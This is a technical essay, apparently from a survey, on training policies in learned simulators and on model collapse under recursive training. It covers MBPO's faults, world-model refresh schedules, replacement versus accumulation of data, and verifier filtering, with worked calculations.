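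MBPO therefore had problems other than inaccurate predictions. One is that networks trained very intensively can lose their ability to learn anything new, and MBPO updates its policy and critic many times per real step. Resetting these networks every 20,000 steps let MBPO outperform ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged body. But when both methods used these resets, SAC did better on most tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental and that current techniques could not close it.

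### Two repairable faults

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil revised that conclusion in their follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025). They trained MBPO's simulator on transitions recorded by successful SAC agents, revealing the data gradually to mimic a running training loop. This ruled out a failing policy's data as the only reason the simulator was poor. They found two faults.

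The first concerned rewards. On humanoid-stand, the recorded rewards were often well above zero, but the simulator's predictions clustered near zero. Each of the simulator's networks predicts the change in state and the reward together, and training minimises their combined error. MBPO rescales the networks' inputs to a common range but not their target outputs, so targets with large values dominate the combined error. Rewards in DeepMind Control lie between 0 and 1, so learning to predict them hardly reduces that error. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled each output separately, the error in predicted rewards almost disappeared.

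A simple calculation shows how this fault can look like a shortage of real data. Suppose a standing humanoid earns a real reward of 0.8 per step and the simulator predicts 0. A critic that trains on both learns roughly the average, which is 0.8 × β:

| Real share β | Average reward, faulty simulator | Average reward, repaired simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

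With the faulty simulator, more real data is better all the way up to 100%, as in the earlier sweep. Once the simulator is repaired, the average is correct at any share of real data. Lai and colleagues' bound has no term for the simulator's fault because their proof assumes the reward is known.

The second fault was that MBPO's simulator predicts how much the state will change in a step. This often makes learning easier because most quantities change slowly. On humanoid-stand, however, the networks' predicted variance was far higher than on a Gym walking task, which made the simulated transitions unreliable. Predicting the next state directly reduced the variance sharply.

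MBPO needed both repairs. With them, it beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed, and it kept its strong results on Gym. Real transitions made up 5% of the policy's training data both before and after the repairs.

The repaired MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect the hopper's touch sensor, because its reading jumps on contact with the ground and a simulator that predicts a bell curve for each quantity models such jumps poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. The sensor is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the earlier experiment MBPO fell short of SAC on hopper even with a perfect simulator.

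Methods that filter simulated data by ensemble disagreement had the same faults. The follow-up tested two of them, MACURA and M2AC, on humanoid-stand. M2AC keeps the half of the simulated transitions with the least disagreement and lowers their rewards slightly in proportion to that disagreement. Both methods failed with the original simulator and succeeded with the repaired one. All members of an ensemble train on the same badly scaled outputs, so they can all predict a reward near zero with little disagreement. M2AC's penalty then lowers a reward that is already too low.

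If a policy improves with more real data, the cause may be the trade-off that Lai and colleagues describe, or it may be a systematic error in the simulator that the real data dilutes. Before collecting more real transitions, developers can check for such an error by comparing predicted and recorded values on held-out data, separately for the reward and each part of the state. An overall error percentage can miss an error in the reward, because the reward is only one of the many values it includes.

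### Policies that train on imagined data

The Dreamer family of agents goes further than MBPO and trains the policy entirely on imagined rollouts. The third version, DreamerV3, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, who ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its simulator learns from real experience. It compresses what the agent observes into a vector, z, and predicts the next vector, the reward and whether the episode continues. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the policy learns to choose actions that lead to a high imagined return, V, calculated backwards from the end of the rollout:

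V(now) = predicted reward + γ · [(1 − λ) · critic's estimate at the next z + λ · V(next)]

λ sets how far the calculation relies on the simulator before it switches to the critic. With λ = 0.95 and a rollout of 15 steps, the calculation includes about 11 predicted rewards on average. No real reward enters it directly, so a fault like MBPO's could do even more damage here. However, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), real trajectories also supply some of the critic's targets.

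Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that DreamerV3 has state-of-the-art sample efficiency on DeepMind Control, where the original MBPO did so badly:

| Method | Real share in the policy's training | Result on DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100% | Learns |
| MBPO, original | 5% | No better than an untrained policy on 7 of 15 tasks |
| MBPO, repaired | 5% | Beats SAC on 5 of those 7 |
| DreamerV3 | 0% | State-of-the-art sample efficiency |

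DreamerV3 differs from MBPO in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of β. It does show that a policy can learn these tasks without training directly on real transitions, provided the simulator learns well enough from them.

The same β of zero can also describe very different supplies of real data. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes five agents that learn from images and follow Dyna's cycle, in which real transitions from the current policy update the simulator. DayDreamer does this on physical robots, so its simulator keeps receiving fresh data about the policy's latest mistakes. Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) instead practises Minecraft tasks in a simulator trained on a fixed dataset, which consists largely of recorded video and actions, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and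 Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). If its policy reaches a situation that the dataset covers poorly, no new transitions correct the simulator.

A policy's share of real data is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing what the simulator trains on, where rollouts start and how developers choose which version of the policy to keep. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives figures for two of these uses of real data. Its policy controls one of two teams of five heroes that fight over a map in a computer game. The policy trains only in a learned simulator, in rollouts of 1,400 steps. Its best version won 70.2% of 600 real games as the side called radiant, but none as the other side, dire. The opponent, a policy supplied with the game, also won no games as dire when it played against itself.

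To measure the value of real data for the simulator, Kieto froze two versions of it and trained the same starting policy twice in each, for 40 updates per run. The policy trained on no real transitions in any run. It ended up winning 49.0% of its radiant games with the simulator from before the loop began, and 58.2% with the one that had also trained on the policy's recent games.

Real games also determined which versions of the policy were kept. Kieto tested each new version in 60 real games per side and penalised the policy in training for moving far from the best version so far. Before this penalty was added, wins in real games repeatedly collapsed within four to six updates, while results in the simulator suggested steady progress.

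The whole project used about 46,000 real games, roughly 38,000 of them to select policies. That came to about 0.2 billion real game steps and 0.5 billion imagined ones, so about 29% of the steps were real, although the policy never trained on the real ones. Kieto suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few real games per update could replace most of the selection games, because both correlated closely with real wins.

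## Retraining the simulator as the policy changes

Kieto's policy won more real games after practising in a simulator that had also trained on the policy's recent games. Those games gave the simulator more data and came from a newer policy, and either could explain the gain. Other 2026 systems update their simulators anywhere from never to continuously, and one of them separates the effect of newer data from the effect of more data.

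### What demonstrations leave out

A simulator trained only on demonstrations has few examples of failure, so it can show failed attempts succeeding, as the one in *VLAW* did. For instance, it can predict recordings of expert grasps well by learning that an object rises whenever the gripper closes and lifts. *GroundedDream* describes generated videos in which an object snaps into the gripper before anything has touched it. The policy then receives images of a successful grasp and starts to carry the object.

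Held-out demonstrations don't reveal this weakness. Suppose a simulator mispredicts 2% of steps in familiar states and 30% in unfamiliar ones. Its error is 2% on demonstrations that contain only familiar states. The same simulator has an error of 4.8% on a policy that takes 10% of its steps in unfamiliar states, and 13.2% on a policy that takes 40% of its steps there.

Recordings of the starting policy's attempts include its typical failures, but they become outdated once training leads the policy to take new routes and touch objects in new ways. In their survey, Wang and colleagues therefore treat updating the simulator as a separate improvement loop, alongside the loops for the data, the rewards and the policy.

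### One refresh between two stages of training

*WoVR* refreshes its simulator once. The main experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks in which a physics engine stands in for the real environment. LIBERO groups its tasks into suites of ten, and for each suite the method has four steps:

1. The starting policy makes 1,500 attempts in the physics engine, and a video generator trains on the recordings to become the simulator.
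2. The policy trains entirely in this simulator.
3. The improved policy makes another 1,000 attempts in the physics engine, and the simulator trains further on them.
4. The policy continues training in the refined simulator.

This raised the average success rate over four suites from 40.5% to 69.5% for a policy that had first learned from one demonstration per task. Training that policy directly on 2,500 attempts in the physics engine, without a simulator, raised the rate to only 44.6%. A policy that had first learned from the full set of demonstrations improved from 88.1% to 96.0%.

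On two of the suites, *WoVR* also varied the simulator's training data:

| Attempts that the simulator trained on | Spatial suite | Object suite | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy, no further training) | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

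Another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 percentage points. When the improved policy made those 1,000 attempts instead, the result was 5.0 points higher than that, with the same total number of attempts. The percentages are consistent with 500 test attempts per suite, the benchmark's standard number. With that many tests, a 1.7-point gap could easily arise by chance, but a 5.0-point gap could not easily do so. The paper gives only one result per version, so some of the gap could come from differences between training runs.

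Some of the 5.0 points may also come from changing simulators halfway. A policy that has learned to exploit one network's errors may lose that advantage when the network's weights change, whatever the new data contain. A run that retrained the simulator halfway with 1,000 more attempts by the starting policy would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The refresh was needed because the policy's success rate in the simulator could keep rising while its success rate in the physics engine lagged behind. The two training curves agreed better after the refresh.

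On physical robots, *WoVR* skipped the refresh to save effort. Instead, the experimenters gathered varied data at the start by running several versions of the policy saved during its supervised training. On a Franka arm, they used six versions saved between 25,000 and 50,000 training steps and recorded 120 attempts per task. Average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. On a less precise arm, with 180 to 210 attempts per task, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. These results therefore show what a simulator can do when it is trained on varied data and then frozen. The recordings contain nothing the policy learned in the simulator, because all the saved versions predate its practice there.

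### Continuous updates on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues retrain their simulator repeatedly while one robot works, rather than in separate rounds. The robot attempts a task for about eight hours, switching to the latest policy between attempts. Every attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, goes into a replay set that the simulator trains on. Each simulator update consists of 400 training steps on a small set of added weights, followed by 100 steps that keep video generation fast.

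Meanwhile, 40 processors search for better actions. Each search starts from an intermediate moment in a recorded attempt and simulates alternatives from there. It uses the same version of the policy and the simulator until it finishes. Otherwise, one action might look better than another only because the simulator had changed between the two tests.

Luo and colleagues don't report how many attempts the robot made. If each attempt and its reset together took a minute, eight hours would allow 480 attempts.

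Their comparison with a frozen simulator covers the other two tasks as well as block extraction. The frozen version kept the simulator from before the loop, which had learned from expert data. The success counts were as follows:

| Task | Trials per version | Successes, frozen simulator | Successes, updated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block extraction | 150 | 97 | 104 |
| Ball tossing | 90 | 24 | 36 |
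| Tabletop curling | 135 | 71 | 87 |

Before the loop, the policy had succeeded in 23 of 90 throws and won 69 of 135 curling games. Practice in the frozen simulator added one successful throw and two wins, which is no measurable improvement. Practice in the updated simulator added 13 successful throws and 18 wins. Over all three tasks, the policy succeeded in 227 of 375 trials with the updated simulator and 192 of 375 with the frozen one. In a statistical test that compares the versions within each task, the probability of such a difference arising by chance is about 1%. The test accounts for chance variation between trials but not for differences between training runs.

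The updated simulator also matched real recordings more closely. Luo and colleagues replayed the robot's actions from 64 recorded curling episodes in both simulators. The average pixel error was 19.5 with the frozen simulator and 13.0 with the updated one, and the gap widened from 2 points in the first quarter of the rollout to 9 in the last. In one episode, the frozen simulator moved a stone that had really come to rest in the centre of the target, which would change the score. The updated simulator had trained on these same 64 episodes, so the test shows that it learned from the recordings but is weaker evidence that it would predict new ones well.

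The experiment can't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data, because the updated simulator trained on both newer and more data than the frozen one. Separating them would have required a third version, updated with the same number of attempts by the original policy.

### A text simulator and a language-model agent

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refines a language-model agent and a text simulator together over three rounds. The agent works in text-based test environments that cover household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and tool use. At each step, the agent drafts an action and the simulator describes what would happen next. The agent then keeps or revises the draft, and the environment executes the chosen action and returns the actual next state.

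The training signals come from several places:

| Signal | What it trains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The next state after an action | Simulator | Environment |
| Probabilities for each word of a predicted state | Simulator | A "teacher" copy of the simulator that also reads the actual next state |
| Expert actions | Agent | Demonstrations |
| Whether an expert action led to a better outcome than the agent's draft | Agent's decision to revise, before the loop starts | Environment |
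| A predicted next state | Agent, as input | Simulator |
| The revised action, and whether to accept it | Agent | Agent |

The simulator therefore receives fresh real data in every round. The teacher's signal combines real and model-generated information, because the teacher is a model that is given the ground truth. Its weights are a running average of the simulator's past weights, so its signal can carry over old errors, but the simulator also trains directly on the actual next state.

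The agent has a weaker connection to the environment. During the loop, it trains on its own revised action whenever its estimate that the draft needs revising and its confidence in the revision are both high enough. Neither score measures whether the revision helped. The agent also keeps training on the demonstrations and the earlier outcome comparisons, but these are a fixed set. The outcome comparisons use task success, so Liu and colleagues' description of the loop as working without external rewards is true only of the later rounds. The comparisons also require the environment to return to an earlier state so that both actions can be tried from it, which a live website usually can't do.

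Liu and colleagues scored each simulator on how well it predicted the changes that an action caused, with 100% as a perfect score:

| Simulator training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 44.9% | 57.3% |
| Real transitions from the current agent | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| The same with the teacher (full method) | 85.4% | 90.3% |

Most of the improvement came with real transitions from the current agent, and the teacher added less. According to the paper, the trained methods share the same data budget. If that holds for these rows, the source of the data mattered more than the quantity, as in *WoVR*.

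Freezing the simulator after its initial training cut the prediction score on household tasks by 26.9% for the smaller model and 29.1% for the larger one. The paper doesn't report what freezing did to the agent's success rate. With the full method, the agent succeeded on 60.2% of tasks with the smaller model and 72.1% with the larger one, averaged over the benchmarks. The strongest method with a fixed simulator reached 51.5% and 69.5%, but it differed from the full method in other ways too.

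### When a frozen simulator is enough

In *GroundedDream*, the simulator stays frozen while the policy trains, and the policy still improves a great deal. On four physical tasks, such as stacking cups and inserting a test tube, successes rose from 62 to 102 out of 200 trials. On three LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 53.3% to 90.0%. That was close to the result of training the policy directly in the physics engine, where there is no simulator error, so updating the simulator could hardly have added much on the LIBERO tasks.

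A replay experiment tested more directly whether the frozen simulator went stale. At the start of policy training, after 25 rounds and after 50, the researchers took 512 imagined attempts, replayed the same actions in the physics engine, and compared the imagined rewards with the replayed outcomes. The agreement score rose from 70.0% to 73.2% and then 86.2%, whereas it should have fallen if the simulator was going stale. However, the result comes from a single training run on one task, and a more skilful policy may produce attempts whose outcomes are easier to predict and judge.

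Before it was frozen, this simulator had trained on the starting policy's attempts, including its failures. The researchers collected 2,500 attempts for each LIBERO suite and 80 for each physical task. They also trained the simulator to make whole rollouts, several seconds long, match recordings of the same actions. With the same 80 attempts per task, this extra training raised the number of successes in 200 physical trials from 78 to 102, a gain of 12 percentage points.

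The contrast with the curling robot probably owes much to what each simulator learned before it was frozen. The frozen simulator that Luo and colleagues tested had learned from expert data, and it gave no measurable improvement on two of three tasks. *WoVR* also tested a simulator that was never refreshed, but it had trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy. It produced 25.8 of the 32.5 percentage points that the full method gained on the two suites. An initial batch of the policy's own attempts may therefore matter more than any later refresh, but the tasks, robots and training methods differ too much to settle this.

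Freezing the simulator is also safer when the policy stays close to recorded behaviour. *GroundedDream* tested a fixed policy with a bowl placed outside the range of positions in the simulator's training data. On one task, real success fell from 17 of 25 attempts (68%) to none. The simulator predicted a fall from 64% to 4%, while the version without the extra training predicted a fall from only 60% to 36%. A good simulator can thus stay accurate when an object is in an unfamiliar position. But the policy did not change in this test, and a policy that invents a new kind of grasp or throw is harder to simulate. The paper lists the fixed simulator as a limitation because the policy may reach states outside the training data.

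### Refreshing on a schedule or when errors appear

*WoVR* refreshes the simulator once, Liu and colleagues update it in three rounds, and Luo and colleagues start a new update as soon as the last one ends. None of them waits for a measured error to pass a threshold or compares their schedule with one that does. Lai and colleagues come closer by training a controller that considers the simulator's held-out error when deciding whether to retrain, but their results don't isolate the effect of that decision.

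Liu and colleagues do use disagreement to decide which state the agent receives during training. They compare the simulator's predicted state with the teacher's. If the two agree well enough, the agent receives the simulator's prediction, and otherwise it receives the actual next state. As the simulator improved, the agent received its predictions more often. This check keeps bad predictions away from the agent, but it doesn't change when the simulator trains.

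A few planned refreshes are easier to staff than continuous updating, because people need to reset the robot only during those periods, while continuous updating occupies the robot and an operator throughout. The interval between refreshes is hard to choose. Kieto's policy began to lose real games within four to six updates when no penalty restrained it. In *GroundedDream*, agreement with the physics engine was still improving after 50 rounds. Although the updates differ in size, an interval copied from one system to the other could be far too long or needlessly short.

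A retraining trigger avoids this guess if it measures the right quantity. The most obvious measure is the gap between imagined and real success rates, but estimating it takes many real attempts. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of imagined attempts and 60% of real ones. With 30 real attempts, the real rate is uncertain by about 18 points either way, so the 20-point gap barely exceeds the uncertainty. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 100 real attempts.

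Replaying each new real attempt in the simulator gives more information per attempt, because every step can be compared with the recording. The replay has to happen before the simulator trains on that attempt, or the error will look too small. Comparing object positions or outcomes is also better than comparing whole images. As *GroundedDream* points out, a wrong grasp may change only a few pixels, so the average pixel error can stay low while the predicted outcome is wrong. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble needs no new real trials, but it misses errors that all members share.

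A trigger will usually change both when the loop collects real data and how much it collects, so a fair comparison of schedules has to fix the total. With a total of 1,000 attempts, for example, one run could collect them all halfway through training, another could collect 250 at each of four planned times, and a third could collect 250 whenever the replay error passed a threshold.

Luo and colleagues train the simulator on the whole replay set at every update. If each update adds the same number of attempts and training samples them evenly, the newest attempts make up 50% of the robot's recordings at the second update but 10% at the tenth. Keeping the old recordings helps the simulator retain what it has learned, but later updates have less effect unless the newest attempts get extra weight.

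## What happens when a model trains on its own output

Luo and colleagues' simulator trains on recordings of real attempts, even old ones, so its own mistakes never become its training data. A policy that learns from its own answers can train on its own mistakes, and a language model can train on earlier models' mistakes if its training text includes their writing. Most research on model collapse studies the language model case.

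### Estimating the same mean repeatedly

The problem appears even in a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model estimates a mean from n real samples, then generates n new samples around its estimate with the correct variance, σ². The estimate from real samples has an error variance of σ²/n, which we will call one unit.

Under replacement, the second round's samples centre on the first estimate, which is already off by e₁. Their average differs from that estimate by a further e₂, so after t rounds the total error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ. These errors are independent, so their variances add up to t units.

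Under accumulation, round t trains on t equal batches. The first t − 1 batches average exactly to the previous estimate, so only the new batch can move it, and that batch makes up 1/t of the pool. The estimate shifts by eₜ/t, which adds 1/t² of a unit:

error variance = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t², which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64 units

Enlarging the training set each round isn't enough to produce this limit. If round t draws t × n samples, all from the latest model, it adds 1/t of a unit, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

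| Error variance, in units | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replacement with a growing set | 1 | 1.5 | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| Accumulation | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved the accumulation result for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, extending Dohmatob and colleagues' proof for replacement. For a model with d coefficients and T samples per round, the unit of error becomes σ²d/(T − d − 1), and the sums do not change.

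With accumulation, the real share falls to 1% by round 100, but the error is still below 1.64 units. He and colleagues point out that this is worse than training on the original real batch alone, which would have given an error of one unit.

Replacing the data each round can reach the same limit if the batches grow fast enough. With t² × n samples in round t, the added variance is again 1/t², but round 100 needs 10,000 times as many samples as round 1. Earlier theory mostly described averages over many possible runs. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthened it by proving that, for linear regression and for fitting bell curves, collapse happens with probability one unless the data grow fast enough or the loop retains them.

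### How rare events disappear

Suppose a model estimates each word's probability from its frequency in a large corpus, then writes a new corpus of the same size. Word frequencies drift up or down at random from one corpus to the next, and a word that occurred once in the first has about a 37% chance of being absent from the second. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and neither that model nor any later model trained the same way can write it again.

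A word that occurs once in the original corpus is more likely than not to disappear within 2 rounds of training. For a word that occurs 10 times, reaching the same odds takes 27 rounds, and for one that occurs 100 times, about 286. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that, in general, the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to its count in the original corpus.

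Common words eventually disappear too. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the process ends with a single surviving outcome, and that each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original probability. A word that makes up 1% of the text therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

A bell curve narrows in a similar way if each round re-estimates its spread from the previous round's samples. The estimated variance is right on average, but the changes multiply from round to round, so a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of its starting value. Suresh and colleagues found that with n samples per round, the spread shrinks to nothing in roughly n rounds.

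Accumulation prevents both outcomes. The original copy of a rare word stays in the pool, so its estimated frequency can become very small but never zero. For the bell curve, *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the level at which the variance settles on average. That level is 98% of the original variance with 100 samples per round and 84% with 10.

### Language models retrained on their own text

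Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles from the wikitext2 dataset. They then measured its perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens (words or word fragments) the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text reduced it from 115 to 34.

The model then wrote an artificial dataset of the same size by generating a 64-token continuation of every 64-token block in the original text. The next generation trained on that dataset, and the researchers continued for nine generations, in five separate runs.

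In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the later training sets contained no original text. When every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, their charts show perplexity staying within about ten points of the starting level. But those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference. The 10% also came from the old dataset each time, so it was not fresh real data.

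Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. As the models collapsed, later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability and lost rare content from the real data. They also produced some unrealistic text that the original model would almost never have written.

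The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the results worse because it keeps the most probable continuations, much like sampling at a low temperature. They also tried penalising repeated phrases, but that doubled the perplexity.

### Image models with no, fixed and fresh real data

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared three ways of supplying real data. They trained one kind of image generator on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits. They measured quality (whether generated images look real), diversity (how much of the real variety they cover) and the overall distance between the generated and real images.

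When models trained on no real data after the first generation, the quality and diversity of their images fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces became more visible with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

Developers often sample only an image generator's more typical outputs because they look better. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained models on outputs selected this way, quality held up or improved, but diversity fell faster than it did without the selection. Generated digits stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each numeral.

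When the real data stayed fixed, each generation of the face model trained on all the original photographs plus a growing pool of synthetic ones. Quality and diversity still declined, but more slowly.

The decline stopped when each generation also trained on fresh real data. In the digit experiment, each generation trained on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 synthetic ones, and the distance from the real images settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 images or 3,000. In a simulation with a bell curve, 100 fresh real samples and 900 synthetic ones per round also led to a stable error that didn't depend on the first model.

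The repeated-mean example shows why fresh real data works better than a fixed set. Suppose every round combines n real samples with n samples from the latest model. If the real samples are the same each time, the error variance settles at 1.33 units because their sampling error never averages out. If they are new each time, it settles at 0.67 units, which is lower than the 1 unit from a single batch of n real samples.

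Synthetic data can help a training loop that also receives fresh real data. In the bell-curve simulations, moderate amounts of synthetic data acted like extra real samples because they carried information from earlier real batches. When sampling was biased towards typical outputs, too much synthetic data made the model worse than one trained on the fresh samples alone. The amount of synthetic data the model could tolerate levelled off as the real batch grew, so loops with plenty of real data could use less synthetic data in proportion to it.

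### Replacement against accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories still count as real data here because no model in the training loop wrote them. After each round, the latest model generated a dataset as large as the original. The next model trained either on that dataset alone or on the original data plus every generated dataset so far. In a third version of the experiment, it trained only on the latest model's output, but on enough of it to match the size of the accumulated data.

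The results below are losses on held-out stories, where lower is better:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 4, replacement with a growing set | Round 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| Same, one fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
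| Same fifth, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

A loss of 1.82 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 6, while a loss of 9.85 means about 1 in 19,000. Sampling at a low temperature therefore did severe damage under replacement but almost no harm over four rounds of accumulation.

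Accumulation also lowered the loss below its starting value, but most of that gain probably came from longer training rather than new information in the synthetic stories. In the experiments on one fifth of the data, adding three synthetic batches reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training on the same real stories three times reduced it to 1.99.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other kinds of model. With a generator of molecular shapes trained on 40,000 examples, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds, while replacement did most of its damage in the first synthetic round. With a generator of celebrity faces, accumulation slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. Glasses and accessories largely disappeared from the generated faces, although the model could still reproduce them from a real photograph that included them.

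### What the dispute is about

Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same curves for the growing pool of face images and saw the error level off at a fairly low value.

The two groups disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues say a loop degrades if its expected distance from reality keeps growing. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, it collapses only if the error grows without limit. An error that climbs from 1 unit towards 1.64 meets only the first definition. A few generations of training can't show whether the error has a limit, because in the table of variances it rises every round either way.

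The other disagreement is about whether it is more realistic to assume that new data replaces old data or adds to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that old web data remains available when a new model appears, and that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. This argument is strong for models trained on web text. In a closed loop, the developer decides what to keep, and some methods discard old rollouts because an outdated policy produced them. For those methods, replacement realistically describes what happens to the synthetic data, though the developer can still keep the real data.

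The π²/6 limit also covers only the random error that comes from finite samples. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and its training procedure may favour certain wrong answers. If such a fault shifts every new estimate by the same amount, b, the total shift after t rounds is t × b under replacement and b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) under accumulation. The accumulation total reaches 2.9b after 10 rounds and 5.2b after 100, and grows without limit.

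If the share of real data stays constant at β, the shift settles at b/β, which is 2b when β = 50% and 10b when β = 10%. Under accumulation the shift has no limit, but it would take more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10b. The lack of a limit may therefore matter little in practice if b is small.

Kazdan and colleagues found a case like this in kernel density estimation, which turns every sample into a small blur and adds the blurs together, so each round blurs the data again. They report that in the simplest version, the error may grow without limit, though very slowly, even under accumulation, and that choosing the blur width carefully prevents this. A systematic fault could also explain why accumulation did not stop the decline in the celebrity faces.

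Nearly all these experiments follow one model and its successors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of several models deliberately training on one another's data.

### A growing pool with a fixed training budget

A practical drawback of accumulation is that each model has to train on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the accumulation result, tested a compromise that keeps all the data in the pool but trains each new model on a random subset of constant size.

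In the repeated-mean example, this subset adds its own sampling error, which the next batch carries into the pool. The error variance is about 2.65 units after ten rounds. It levels off at about 2.93, even though the number of real samples in each training set keeps falling. This limit is nearly twice the one for full accumulation.

Kazdan and colleagues found that the error with a fixed budget was between the errors for accumulation and replacement in each of five settings: fitting a bell curve, kernel density estimation, linear regression, training a language model on TinyStories, and fine-tuning one on human-rated answers to instructions. The fixed-budget error usually levelled off, while the error under replacement typically kept growing. In a separate fine-tuning comparison, they confirmed the difference between replacement and full accumulation for much larger models than in the earlier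 tests, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

They then tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training data. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model once on each of many mixtures of real and synthetic answers. Both the number and the share affected the loss, but the number explained 59% of the variation and the share explained 34%.

With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a modest amount of synthetic data helped, and about 1,024 synthetic examples worked best. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always hurt. Removing all of it sometimes lowered the loss more than doubling the real data did. Each experiment was a single round of training on unfiltered output, so the results show the immediate value of synthetic data but not the effect of reusing it in a loop.

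### When a verifier can replace fresh real data

A verifier checks synthetic outputs and discards those it rejects. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites work by Feng and colleagues on verification as one way to bring outside information into a training loop. According to the paper, verification, guidance during generation and fresh real data can each prevent decline. The paper also reports that its own training method prevents decline with only a fixed real dataset and no other outside information.

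A filter improves accuracy only if it accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones:

odds of being correct after filtering = odds before × (acceptance rate for correct outputs ÷ false-positive rate)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and each new model is exactly as accurate as the filtered answers it trained on:

| Filter | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy after one round | After two rounds |
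|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good external verifier | 90% | 10% | 86% | 98% |
| Uninformative filter | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge that prefers the model's usual mistakes | 60% | 80% | 33% | 27% |

At its original threshold, the judge in *VLAW* would raise the share of true successes from the policy's initial 46% to only about 57%. The table also assumes constant acceptance rates, but these change once a policy learns to exploit its judge.

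An external verifier can replace some fresh real data because it contains information that the generator lacks. Tests encode what a program should do, and a judge trained on human labels carries information from those labels. The loop still depends on ground truth, but uses it to check outputs instead of training the generator on it directly.

A model that filters its own output by its own judgement may add no information. If it keeps the answers it considers most probable, the effect resembles sampling at a low temperature, and a confident mistake passes as easily as a correct answer. Self-checking can still help when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as when a model substitutes its solution back into an equation. The 2026 review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that text models usually stop improving after a few rounds of self-refinement, that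 they often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is, and that flawed reflection can reinforce a false belief. The review cites other work for these findings and does not test whether self-filtering causes collapse.

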